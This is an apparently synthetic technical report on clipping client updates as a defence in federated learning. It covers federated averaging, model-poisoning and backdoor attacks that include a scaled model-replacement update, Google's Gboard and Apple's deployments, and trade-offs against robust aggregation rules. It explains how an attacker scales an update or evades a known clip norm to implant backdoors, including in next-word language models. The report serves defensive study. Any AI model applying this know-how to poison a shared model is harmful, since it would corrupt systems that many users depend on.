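# Norm-bounding as a defence in production federated learning: why it is used and what it costs

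## How federated averaging works and what a norm bound does to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Phones, hospitals or banks download the current model, train it briefly on their own records and send back the resulting change. A central server combines the changes to update the model, and the process repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold data such as typed messages and photos that are useful for training but often too private to upload.

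Federated averaging is vulnerable because the server accepts updates from machines that its operator does not control, and nobody at the server can inspect the data behind them. Norm-bounding, also known as norm clipping, is one of the simplest precautions. The server measures the length of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed limit, which takes about one line of code. How much protection this gives depends on how the server averages the updates.

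### One round of training

Each participating device or organisation is a client, and training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, divide a round into five steps:

1. The server picks n clients from those that are eligible. A phone usually has to be idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Those clients download the current model and a training program.
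3. Each client runs the program on its own data. Typically this means some passes of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's numbers in small steps that reduce its error.
4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model.

An update is a difference. If the model is a vector w of d numbers (d often runs to millions) and client i ends its local training at wᵢ, then its update is Δᵢ = wᵢ − w. With equal weights, the server computes

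new w = w + η × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where η, the server learning rate, sets how much of the average change the server applies. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, showed that plain federated averaging is the case η = 1, in which the new model is exactly the average of the clients' models. Written this way, the formula invites variations. An operator can pick another η, or feed the average into a more elaborate rule such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for every number in the model. Plain averaging remains the reference point, and *FDA-Opt* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning models across many clients, still describes it as the most widely used algorithm.

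The original algorithm also weights each client by its share of the training examples, so a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. Equal weights make the formulas easier to read, but weighting by example count affects security.

Clients in federated learning can be devices or organisations. In cross-device federated learning they are phones or other gadgets. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 of them in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. Most devices take part at most once. In cross-silo federated learning the clients are perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, and most or all of them take part in every round. The main difference for an attacker is the number of chances to attack, since a malicious phone may get only one while a malicious bank gets one every round.

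### Ways to poison a model

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls some of the clients corrupts their training data and lets the normal software compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker also takes over the software and writes the update directly. Data poisoning is formally a special case of model poisoning, since bad data ends up as a bad update, but a model poisoner can also send updates that no data could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is 0 or 1 whatever the data. A model poisoner can submit a gradient of 50, which no choice of training examples can produce.

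To get that extra power, the attacker has to break into each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the practical limit at about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. These figures are judgements based on the literature and conversations with practitioners, and nobody has measured them in the field.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Untargeted poisoning is meant to make the model worse on all inputs. The damage can be hard to notice, because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may have no way of knowing that it would otherwise have reached 85%. A backdoor makes the model err on inputs the attacker has chosen, while it behaves normally on the rest. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a next-word predictor to finish certain sentences with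 a word of the attacker's choice.

### How one client can replace the whole model

The same paper shows how badly exposed a plain average is. Suppose the attacker has prepared a complete model v and wants everybody to end up with it. Late in training the honest updates point in various directions and roughly cancel, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker then sends

(n/η) × (v − w)

The server multiplies the scaled update by η/n, which undoes the scaling, and adds the result to w. The new model is v plus a small remainder from the honest clients. With η = 1 the scaling factor is n, so a client can replace the model by multiplying its update by the number of clients in the round.

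Bagdasaryan and colleagues use n for the number of enrolled clients, not just those in the round, but the outcome is the same. In their word-prediction experiment, with 100 clients per round, the scaling factor was about 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. Poisoned data without the scaling failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The attacker does not need to know n and η, because it can raise the factor a little each round and observe the effect on the model.

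For weighted averages, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the attacker's scaling factor as the total number of examples in the round divided by η times the attacker's own number of examples. An attacker with a larger share of the examples therefore needs to scale its update less.

Untargeted attacks are even cruder, because any sufficiently long vector in a bad direction will ruin the average. A client with a software fault can send one by accident.

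### The clipping rule

All of these cases depend on length, and length is what norm-bounding removes. The rule is

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean norm of the update, the square root of the sum of the squares of its d entries, and C is the clip norm, the largest length that the operator allows. If C = 2, the rule multiplies an update of length 5 by 0.4, which reduces its length to 2, and leaves an update of length 1.5 unchanged. The server then averages all the updates, scaled or not. Geometrically, the rule moves any point outside a ball of radius C to the nearest point on its surface.

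Two years before Sun and colleagues tested this formula against backdoors, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) used it for privacy in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. They also tried a variant that gives each layer of the neural network its own limit, because the layers' updates can differ greatly in length. If the limits are C₁ to Cₘ, the whole update has length at most √(C₁² + … + Cₘ²), so everything below about C also applies to that figure. The rule has hardly changed since. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a design for banks and hospitals, applies it unaltered on each client, then replaces the average with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each number in the model.

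Sun and colleagues, whose paper is usually cited for the defence, write the clipped aggregate as a sum, without dividing by n. An implementer who copies that line and leaves the server learning rate at 1 gets a limit on each client that is n times looser than intended.

### Clipping or rejecting

Instead of clipping an update longer than the threshold C, the server could discard it, and Sun and colleagues start from that idea. But they assume a strong attacker who knows C and never sends a longer update, so the server would neither reject nor clip what the attacker sends. Under both rules the attacker can add any vector of length up to C to the average, and nothing longer, so in that sense the two defences are equivalent.

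It is reasonable to design for an attacker who knows the norm bound, C. Clients may need to know C because some encrypted systems require them to clip their own updates. Even without being told C, an attacker can estimate it from the lengths of normal updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who evades the defence by training the malicious model to completion, then scaling its update up to the bound. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) uses the same method.

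Rejection and clipping have different effects when a client doesn't know the bound. If a clumsy attacker or a broken phone sends a vector of length 500, it contributes nothing under rejection but a vector of length C under clipping, so rejection is better in this case. Clipping is better for honest clients with unusual data, who may produce long updates. Rejection discards what they learned, while clipping keeps the direction of the update and only shortens it.

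Google's TensorFlow Federated library includes `tff.learning.secure_aggregator`, which by default sets extremely large values to zero to guard against corrupted data, then clips the remaining updates to a moderately high norm to guard against outliers. The tutorial *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* describes a zeroing threshold somewhat above the largest values seen so far, so zeroing should normally affect only corrupted data.

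### How much influence is left

Suppose k of the n clients in a round are malicious. After clipping, each of their updates has length at most C. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so together they contribute at most kC to the total. The server multiplies the total by η/n. The malicious clients can therefore move the model in that round by at most

η × k × C / n

The attackers reach this maximum only if all k updates have full length and point the same way, which they can easily arrange by colluding. Without clipping, there is no such limit, even when k is 1.

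With 100 equally weighted clients and a server learning rate of 1, an attacker who wants to shift the model by a distance of 5 sends an update of length 500, since 500/100 = 5. If the operator clips updates at C = 2, the attacker contributes only 2/100 = 0.02, which is 1/250 of the intended shift. The attacker can then no longer replace the model in one round, unless the replacement lies within 0.02 of the model that the round would have produced without the attack. A bound of 2 is plausible for a small model; in the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, nine in ten honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds.

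In theory, the same attacker can get around this limit by taking part in every round and always pushing in the same direction. Its updates add up to 5 after 250 rounds if the honest clients do nothing to correct them. In practice, honest clients often will correct them, because when the model gets worse on their data, their updates push it back. How strongly they push back depends on whether the damage affects the model's performance on their data.

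One malicious organisation among 100 in a cross-silo system can take part in all 250 rounds, which is much harder for an attacker using phones. If a fraction f of a large population is malicious, a round of n clients contains fn malicious clients on average, and the limit becomes η × f × C per round, whatever the value of n. Larger rounds dilute each attacker but include proportionally more of them, so they help against a lone device but not against a fixed share of the population. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest, rounds of 100 clients include a malicious one about once every 100 rounds. The 250 appearances would then take some 25,000 rounds, well beyond the usual 500 to 10,000.

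The limit as stated rests on two conditions that real systems may not meet.

The weights have to be equal, or at least capped. Suppose 99 honest clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 9,900. The attacker then holds half the total weight, so its clipped update moves the model by 1 instead of the 0.02 it would under equal weights, a 50-fold increase. McMahan and colleagues, in the privacy paper, address this by capping the number of examples credited to any user. In general, malicious clients can move the model by at most η × C × (their share of the total weight) in one round.

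The norm bound directly limits how far the model moves only if the server also applies the average as it is. With the adaptive rules that Reddi and colleagues propose, the server divides each entry of the step by a running estimate of that entry's recent size. This can amplify a small change to a part of the model that rarely moves. Clipping still limits the input to the server's rule, but how far the model moves has to be calculated separately.

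### Length and direction

Clipping multiplies an update by a single number, so it doesn't change the update's direction. An attacker can still choose any direction in a space of perhaps millions of dimensions. Nearly every honest update in the round counteracts an attempt to ruin the model for everyone, but honest updates may hardly counteract a backdoor that concerns inputs few honest clients have. The same 0.02 per round can therefore be harmless in the first case and useful to the attacker in the second.

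Several designs try to add what the norm bound lacks. *Thermo-FL* (2026), a system for fine-tuning language models on small devices, rejects updates above a norm limit and then also rejects those that are out of line with the recent course of training, precisely because an update of acceptable length may still point somewhere harmful. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) takes on attacks that spread their effect over many rounds. Its rule, centred clipping, limits each update's distance from a reference point v instead of its distance from zero:

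new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (Δᵢ − v) × min(1, C / ‖Δᵢ − v‖)

When the reference point v is zero and the rule runs once, it is ordinary norm-bounding. For a given C, one malicious update can still shift the result by up to C/n. But a good v, such as a decent estimate of the honest average, lies close to the honest updates, so the operator can choose a smaller C without clipping them. The paper combines this with momentum, a running average over past rounds, so that the noise in any single round is less likely to mask a small but persistent bias.

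### Secure aggregation, attestation and differential privacy

Three other techniques often run alongside a norm bound, and they affect how an operator can use it.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. This protects clients' privacy, because a server that saw a single update might infer things about that client's data. It also prevents the server from measuring the norm of any individual update.

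Attestation checks that a participating device is genuine and is running genuine software. A strong form uses a trusted execution environment, which is isolated hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Avent and colleagues point out that this proof only identifies the program, so someone still has to establish that the program does what it should.

Differential privacy limits how much one participant's data can change the distribution of trained models. For any two datasets that differ by one client's entire data, and any set of possible models, the probability that training on one dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the other dataset, plus a small allowance δ. Training meets this limit by clipping each update to a norm of at most C and adding noise to the sum with a standard deviation of z × C, where z is the noise multiplier.

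## What production systems are documented to do

Google has clipped updates in production since 2020, and by early 2024 it had released more than 30 keyboard models trained this way. Its engineers describe clipping as a privacy measure that differential privacy requires. When they write about hostile phones, they discuss attestation rather than clipping. Neither Google's deployment papers nor Apple's present a norm bound as a defence against poisoning, although people often cite one of Google's as if it did.

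Clipping limits an attacker whatever the operator's reason for using it. But an operator who clips for privacy may have the phones' own software do the clipping. That is reasonable if the operator trusts the phones, but useless against an attacker who has rewritten the software. Anyone looking for a precedent therefore has to check why a system clips and whether it does so on the phones or on the server.

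### Google's 2019 system paper

In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) described the system that Google runs on Android phones. To their knowledge, it was the first production-level implementation of federated learning. The paper is mostly about scheduling, dropped connections and server architecture, and its main text describes no limit on the length of an update.

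The system served about 10 million daily active devices across several applications, with up to 10,000 taking part at once. A typical round used a few hundred phones, because adding more had diminishing returns. The server selected 130% of the number needed, since 6% to 10% dropped out and it discarded the slowest. Federated averaging was the main algorithm. One model predicted the next word in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. It had about 1.4 million parameters and trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on text from 1.5 million users.

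Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so the server could not vet them by user account. They relied on Android's remote attestation, which helps to ensure that only genuine devices and applications join, and they credit it with "some protection against data poisoning" by compromised devices. In this report's terms, attestation mainly hinders model poisoning, because it makes it harder to take part with altered software. Someone who feeds bad data to unaltered software still passes the check. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that content farms might use uncompromised phones this way to steer a model, but they put such attacks outside the scope of the paper.

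Phones also did not use a model until it had finished training, and engineers compared the finished model with alternatives in live experiments. Bonawitz and colleagues present these experiments mainly as a way to detect bias in which phones take part, but they expect them to reveal an inferior model whatever the cause. The experiments would presumably catch a badly damaged model, but would probably miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

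Secure aggregation was optional. The computation it requires of the server grows with the square of the number of clients, which in practice limits it to hundreds of clients at a time. For larger rounds, the server ran the protocol separately within groups of clients, then added up the group totals without secure aggregation.

The paper's only link to clipping is a footnote in the section on secure aggregation. It says that differential privacy can strengthen the system's privacy and that "the techniques of McMahan et al. (2018) are currently implemented". Those techniques, which first appeared in a 2017 version of the McMahan paper, clip each user's update before adding noise, so Google's platform was able to clip in 2019. The footnote does not name a model trained that way, and the paper gives no specific privacy guarantees, on the grounds that these depend on the application.

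In a later post, *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, the Google researchers McMahan and Thakurta (2022) write that Google first deployed the algorithm to mobile devices in 2020, which makes it doubtful that any real phone was using the feature yet. Bonawitz and colleagues are therefore a good source for the system's scale, attestation and optional secure aggregation, but a poor one for norm-bounding in production. They do not support the claim that Google used it against attackers.

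### Clipping reaches the keyboard

*Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) documents clipping in a production system that trained a next-word model on phones whose owners typed in Spanish. Training ran for 2,000 rounds over about three weeks. Each phone clipped its update to a maximum length of 0.8. In each round, the server averaged 20,000 clipped updates and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.000032 to each number in the average. Multiplying that standard deviation by the 20,000 updates and dividing by the clipping length gives a noise multiplier of 0.8.

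The aim was to stop anyone with access to the finished model from extracting its training text, which can include private chats and searches. Google sends the model to millions of phones and cannot realistically control who examines it there. The threat model assumes a trustworthy server and does not include clients that try to damage the model.

The bound would still restrict such a client if the client applied it. With equal weights, one phone can shift a round's average by at most 0.8/20,000, or 0.00004. Two details of the deployment make this a weaker security limit than it looks.

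In the published pseudocode, the phone clips the update and the server does not check the update's length again. An attacker who has replaced the phone's software can skip the clipping. If production matched the pseudocode, it relied on whatever measures kept altered software out of the system to prevent overlong updates.

The server also used momentum, with a coefficient of 0.99. Each step of the model includes 99% of the previous step, so an update keeps moving the model long after its own round. Its effects add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 times the initial one. A single clipped update could eventually move the model by 0.004, instead of the 0.00004 that the basic formula gives. That is still very little, but an operator who uses momentum should allow for the increase.

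### A privacy test that resembles an attack

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether their model memorised rare text. The test is relevant to poisoning, though they do not present it that way.

The researchers made up 27 phrases, each of five random Spanish words, and planted them on 189 synthetic devices that trained alongside the real phones. Each phrase appeared on 1, 4 or 16 devices, and each of those devices held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of the phrase. After training, the researchers gave the model the first two words of each phrase and checked whether the remaining three were among its five most likely continuations.

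No phrase that was on only one device passed this test, even when it made up the device's entire training set. Of the nine phrases on 4 devices, one passed. Of the nine on 16 devices, the six with 14 or 200 copies per device passed, and the three with a single copy did not.

This is a good result for privacy, since the model did not learn one person's odd phrase, and a keyboard arguably ought to learn a phrase that sixteen people keep typing. It is less comforting for security that sixteen devices running the normal training procedure taught a production model to complete phrases chosen by someone else, despite both the clipping and the noise. This is data poisoning, and its effect is close to that of the next-word backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted.

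The synthetic devices took part more often than real phones because they were always available and ignored the scheduling that spaces out real phones' participation. Each took part in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds. On average, about 9 of the 20,000 clients in a round carried a given phrase, or 0.046%, which is within the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated the population at 4 million phones, so an average phone took part about ten times. An attacker using ordinary phones would have needed roughly 1,800 of them to appear as often as the sixteen synthetic devices did.

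The threshold is very rough because it comes from one training run with three phrases per setting. The phrases were also easy targets because hardly any honest user types those five random words in that order, so honest updates did little to undo them.

### From one model to a company rule

The 2020 model had no formal privacy guarantee because the proof required the server to choose clients uniformly at random from a population of known size, and real phones connect only when they are eligible. In February 2022, McMahan and Thakurta announced a Spanish model trained with DP-FTRL, a newer algorithm whose guarantee does not depend on random selection. DP-FTRL correlates its noise between rounds so that some of it cancels out over time. Training used 6,500 phones per round, and each phone could take part at most once in 24 hours.

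In one remark, McMahan and Thakurta come close to valuing the norm bound for its own sake. They regard training with user-level differential privacy as a substantial step forward even when the formal guarantee is very weak, because such training requires the operator to limit how sensitive the model is to any one user's data. Their concern is privacy, but a norm bound used for security limits the same sensitivity.

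The method then spread quickly. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2023) reports more than twenty Gboard language models trained with DP-FTRL, two of them also with secure aggregation. The models suggest the next word, complete phrases and re-rank candidate words. All of Gboard's neural next-word models now had a formal differential privacy guarantee, and Google would require one for every future launch of a neural language model in Gboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage et al., 2023), a white paper from June of that year, gives the same rule for new training tasks and describes a plan to upgrade the remaining older language models within 2023.

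*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 more than 30 on-device language models with user-level differential privacy had been deployed, in more than 7 languages and 15 countries. Xu and Zhang knew of no larger deployment of user-level differential privacy. The privacy guarantees varied widely. The 2022 Spanish model had ε = 8.9, which allows one user's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 7,300 in the worst case. A Portuguese model for Brazil, trained with over 12,000 phones per round, reached ε = 0.994, which lowers that factor to 2.7.

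Xu and colleagues clip every update in both of the algorithms they publish, one with secure aggregation and one without. Google's rule therefore makes a norm bound compulsory for new Gboard language models, although it is a rule about privacy guarantees. (How Google sets the clip norm for these models is a matter for the section on choosing the bound.)

The rule does not cover Google's other products or Gboard's other models, such as one with about 1,000 parameters that helps decide when to correct a keystroke. McMahan and Thakurta mention that the "Hey Google" detector, suggested replies in Messages and text selection use federated learning, but they do not describe how the server combines model updates in those features.

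### What Google does about hostile phones

In the 2023 white paper, Zhang and colleagues write that each phone's request to the server carries an attestation token "to protect against botnets", in which an attacker controls many devices. The service uses the token to verify the client's integrity and discards it before aggregation. Attestation had also been Google's stated defence against hostile clients four years earlier, in the paper by Bonawitz and colleagues.

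Some of the privacy measures also help against attackers. Raising the number of phones per round from a few hundred to 6,500 dilutes a lone attacker's influence. Limits on how often a phone can participate help more, because they prevent an attacker from slowly pushing the model over hundreds of rounds. In the Brazilian run, each phone could contribute at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

These participation limits also depend on honest software. McMahan and Thakurta explain that each device records which models it has contributed to and does not join later rounds. Xu and colleagues describe a timer on the phone for the same purpose. A modified phone could bypass either mechanism, so attestation supports the participation limit as well as the clipping.

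*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2025), an overview by Google researchers, mentions clipping only as an ingredient of differential privacy. It also proposes moving much of the computation off the phones. A phone would upload encrypted data, and a trusted execution environment in the data centre would compute the phone's update and combine it with the others.

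Daly and colleagues propose moving training from phones to trusted hardware to make privacy verifiable and to allow bigger models, since phones can only train models of about 10 to 20 million parameters. Someone with a hacked phone could still upload bad data to poison the model but could no longer write an update directly, and the operator could clip updates in code that the attacker doesn't control. They present the design as a prototype with several unsolved problems, including possible leaks from the trusted hardware.

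### Defaults in TensorFlow Federated

Google's open-source library, TensorFlow Federated, comes closer to treating a norm bound as a defence. Its *tff.learning.robust_aggregator* function computes an average with zeroing and clipping both on by default. It adds no noise, so the clipping cannot be for privacy. However, the documentation gives the reasons as corrupted data and outliers, not attackers.

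The clipping and zeroing thresholds both adapt during training. In the tutorial, TensorFlow recommends a clip norm that follows the 80th percentile of update lengths, so that clipping shortens about one update in five. The zeroing threshold is twice the estimated 98th percentile of the updates' largest single entries, plus one. If an update's largest entry exceeds this threshold, the library replaces the whole update with zeros.

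This is weak evidence that anyone uses norm-bounding in production. The defaults apply once a developer has chosen this aggregator, and the documentation does not show that the library's training routines choose it automatically. The tutorial starts from a plain weighted mean, which remains available. The developers draw on "experience over many problems" for their recommendation, so somebody has evidently used what they recommend, but they name no product. The evidence connecting the library to production is stronger for differential privacy, because McMahan and Thakurta state that the mechanism behind their Spanish model is available in the open-source code.

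By default, the robust aggregator also weights clients, typically by their number of examples. It applies the weights after clipping, so a client can still gain influence by exaggerating its count. Developers who do use the aggregator as a defence can prevent this by setting `weighted=False`.

### Apple, Meta and systems for organisations

Apple first built its system to evaluate and tune software such as speech recognition on people's devices, and later added federated learning of neural networks. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attestation mechanism, similar to Google's, that admits only genuine devices. Users must also have opted in. For privacy, each device adds noise to its update and encrypts it, and the server adds more noise to the updated model.

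Paulik and colleagues do not mention clipping. Apple very probably does limit each update in some way, but this is an inference from the fact that adding noise guarantees differential privacy only if each update's influence is bounded. They do not say which norm Apple might use, how large the limit is, or whether the device or the server applies it. The server could apply it, since Apple's aggregation service decrypts the individual updates in memory before averaging them.

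Daly and colleagues cite Meta's production system, Papaya, for asynchronous training, in which the server does not wait for a whole group of phones to finish, and for using trusted hardware to hide individual updates. We can't infer from either feature whether Meta clips updates.

Public accounts of federated learning among organisations tend to describe software instead of deployments. The white paper *IBM Federated Learning* (2020) presents a Python framework for companies with data in separate data centres or clouds, and advertises a large library of algorithms, any of which a bank using the framework may choose. A clipping option in this or another framework, such as NVIDIA FLARE or Flower, would show only that an operator could use a norm bound. Showing that a hospital or bank actually does requires a statement about a particular system, preferably with the clip norm and the place where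 the clipping happens.

### Did applications use only plain averaging?

In September 2020, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported using clipping to train a production Spanish model. The training fits Shejwalkar and colleagues' definition of norm-bounding, with noise added to the average afterwards. Shejwalkar and colleagues' August 2021 claim that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule applications used in practice, which they attributed to its efficiency, is therefore wrong if taken literally.

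The four references behind their statement are also too little evidence for a claim about all applications. One is a Google blog post from 2017, three years before the Spanish model. Another is IBM's white paper, which describes a framework with many algorithms. The third is Apple's paper, in which the server averages updates that already contain privacy noise. The last is a web page about a credit-risk project at WeBank, a Chinese bank.

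The authors probably knew about the Spanish model, since two of them, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, and Ramaswamy and colleagues thank Kairouz in their acknowledgements. They probably treated clipping for differential privacy as a privacy technique and did not count it as an aggregation rule. If so, their statement means that operators had not replaced the average with a rule meant to withstand bad updates. The deployment papers from Google and Apple are consistent with this narrower claim but can't prove it, since a company may have good reasons not to publish its defences.

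Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper has "production" in its title, but its experiments were simulations. Because real federated datasets are proprietary, the researchers used public collections of handwritten characters, small photographs and shopping records, divided among 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients. They chose the share of malicious clients and the number of clients per round to resemble real deployments. Their conclusion that norm-bounding is enough to protect production systems from untargeted poisoning is a recommendation based on those simulations, so it isn't evidence of what operators do.

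## Why operators choose a norm bound over other robust aggregation rules

A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a method that limits the effect of bad updates. Researchers have proposed many such rules, several with proofs that the norm bound lacks. Google still uses the average, but clips the updates first. Its documented reasons for clipping are that differential privacy requires it and that it limits the damage from outliers.

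Operators may choose clipping over another robust rule, such as a median, for three further reasons. Clipping takes little computation, it works when the server sees only the sum of client updates, and it keeps most of what unusual clients have learned. These are inferences from research papers, since the deployment papers from Google and Apple don't compare aggregation rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues, a team partly from Google, come closest to an operator's view. They argue that a rule is usable in production only if it gives accurate models while using little computation and memory.

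### The main alternatives

Suppose five clients send the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. The average is 202, even though four of the five clients sent 4 or less.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values for each entry of the update, which here is 3. The trimmed mean also handles each entry separately, but it drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest, where m is the number of bad clients the operator expects. With m = 1, the result is again 3.

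Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest others, then returns only the update with the smallest total. In the example, 2 and 3 tie for the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats the selection several times and averages the selected updates.

A norm bound of 5 reduces the 1,000 to 5, which makes the average 3. All of these rules handle one extreme value, so operators choose between them for other reasons.

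### Computation and memory

Clipping updates to a norm bound takes less computation than a median or trimmed mean, and far less than Krum or Multi-Krum. For example, Xu and colleagues trained Google's smaller Gboard language models, which have d = 2.4 million parameters, with n = 6,500 phones per round. To clip, the server processes every entry of every update, which takes about n × d, or 1.6 × 10^10, operations. A median or trimmed mean requires sorting 6,500 values for each parameter, which takes roughly 13 times as many. Krum and Multi-Krum compute the distance between each of the 21 million pairs of updates, which takes about 10^14 operations, some 6,000 times as many as clipping.

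Despite that ratio, the absolute computing times are modest. At a trillion operations per second, clipping takes about a sixtieth of a second, sorting for the median takes a fifth of a second, and computing Krum's pairwise distances takes 100 seconds. The Gboard model that Bonawitz and colleagues described completed a round about every two and a half minutes. An extra 100 seconds would be a significant delay, but a data centre can split the work among many machines. Computation is therefore a fair objection to Krum in large rounds but a weak one to the median. It hardly matters among 20 hospitals, which form only 190 pairs.

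Clipping has a clearer advantage in memory use. A server that clips and averages can add each update to a running total and then delete the update. The total takes up about 10 MB at four bytes per parameter. A server that computes an exact median in the ordinary way has to keep all 6,500 updates until the last one arrives, which takes about 62 GB.

### Working with only a sum

Clipping fits well with secure aggregation because how far an update shrinks depends only on C and the update. Each client can clip its update before encrypting it, and the server still needs only the sum. The server can't work out a median from a sum. The five numbers above add up to 1,010, but so do five copies of 202, which have a different median. Krum is an even worse fit because it outputs a single client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

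Cryptographers can compute medians and distances on hidden data, but secure computation is generally most efficient for linear functions such as a weighted mean. Even computing the norms of n updates with d dimensions takes on the order of n × d private multiplications, according to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), which avoids this by first compressing the updates to fewer dimensions. For Gboard, that would mean 1.6 × 10^10 cryptographic operations, while the same number of ordinary operations on visible data takes only a moment.

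But a norm bound isn't the only defence that works through sums. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, approximate the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models. The server sends out a guess, and each client weights its own model less the further it lies from that guess. Secure aggregation then yields the weighted average, which becomes the next guess. A few passes are enough, and the method needs about three times the communication of ordinary averaging. (Shejwalkar and colleagues list this rule's computing cost as proportional to n², which looks too high for a procedure made of a few averages.)

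However, clients have to compute their weights honestly. Pillutla and colleagues point out that no rule built from secure averages can withstand clients that also cheat during aggregation. A norm bound has the same weakness when clients clip their own updates. The ease of combining clipping with secure aggregation is therefore an advantage for privacy, but it is an advantage for security only if something else, such as a cryptographic proof, checks the norm.

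Secure aggregation also can't explain most of what Google has done. Only two of the models that Xu and colleagues report used secure aggregation, which was notably slower, so it didn't prevent Google from using a median for the others.

### Differential privacy requires the bound anyway

The sensitivity of a sum is the most it can change when one client's update is added or removed. If every update has length at most C, the sensitivity is C. Without a bound, the sensitivity is infinite, and no finite amount of noise can hide a client's contribution.

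With the bound, noise of standard deviation zC is enough to obscure whether any one client took part. Google used z = 7 for these models. If we assume for simplicity that the noise is Gaussian and independent in each round, an observer who wants to know whether a certain phone took part has to distinguish two bell curves of standard deviation 7C, one centred on the sum without the phone's update and the other on the sum with it. The centres are at most C apart, so the curves almost coincide. Even the best possible guess from that round's noisy sum would be right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the phone could send an update of length 100C, the centres would be about 14 standard deviations apart and the observer would practically always be right.

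Google's DP-FTRL algorithm uses correlated noise, which changes the calculations, but it still needs a norm bound. Xu and colleagues state that clipping is "required for DP even if we did not want to use SecAgg" (secure aggregation). Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, and rounding can make a clipped update slightly longer than the bound C, so they calculate the privacy guarantee from a slightly larger bound.

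The best-documented reason for clipping is that an operator who already has to clip updates for privacy gets a norm bound without writing more code. The operator can still add a robust rule on top. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* adds a trimmed mean, and its clipping both calibrates the noise and limits how far a malicious update can stray before the trimming.

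An average needs less noise than a median to give the same privacy guarantee. When one client replaces its clipped update with another, the average moves by at most 2C/n, but the median can move by as much as 2C. This happens when half of the other clients send +a in every entry and half send −a, with a chosen so that each update has length C. The last client then decides the median of every entry, and switching from +a to −a moves the result by 2C. A privacy guarantee has to cover this case even though real updates are seldom so evenly balanced, so the noise for a median has to be n times as large as for an average. A trimmed mean is much less sensitive than a median, but the operator still has to work out its sensitivity separately.

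### Clients with unusual data

A rule that ignores outliers can't distinguish an attacker from an honest person who types in a rare dialect, so it can hurt the model even when there is no attack.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* demonstrates the problem with handwritten digits. Sixteen clients trained on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before, so the two most common made up about 75% of the images. Each client computed its update from one image at a time. With the median, the geometric median or Krum, accuracy stuck at about 75% because the model learned only the two most common digits. The trimmed mean did not have this problem. All the clients drew from the same pool of data, so these rules can fail even when no client is unusual.

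Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, divided unevenly among 1,000 simulated devices. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) ran a harsher test in *SparseFed*, giving each simulated device images from only one category and using 100 devices per round. The table shows accuracy without attackers, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' results in the middle column and those from *SparseFed* on the right.

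| Rule | Server operations grow with | Accuracy with 1,000 clients | Accuracy with one category per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nd | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| Norm bound | nd | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| Multi-Krum | n²d | 86.2% | not tested |
| Median | nd log n | 84.2% | 10.0% |
| Krum | n²d | 46.9% | 10.0% |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy. Panda and colleagues say Krum fails because it chooses a single update, which fits the model to one device's few images. They say the median fails because it differs from the mean.

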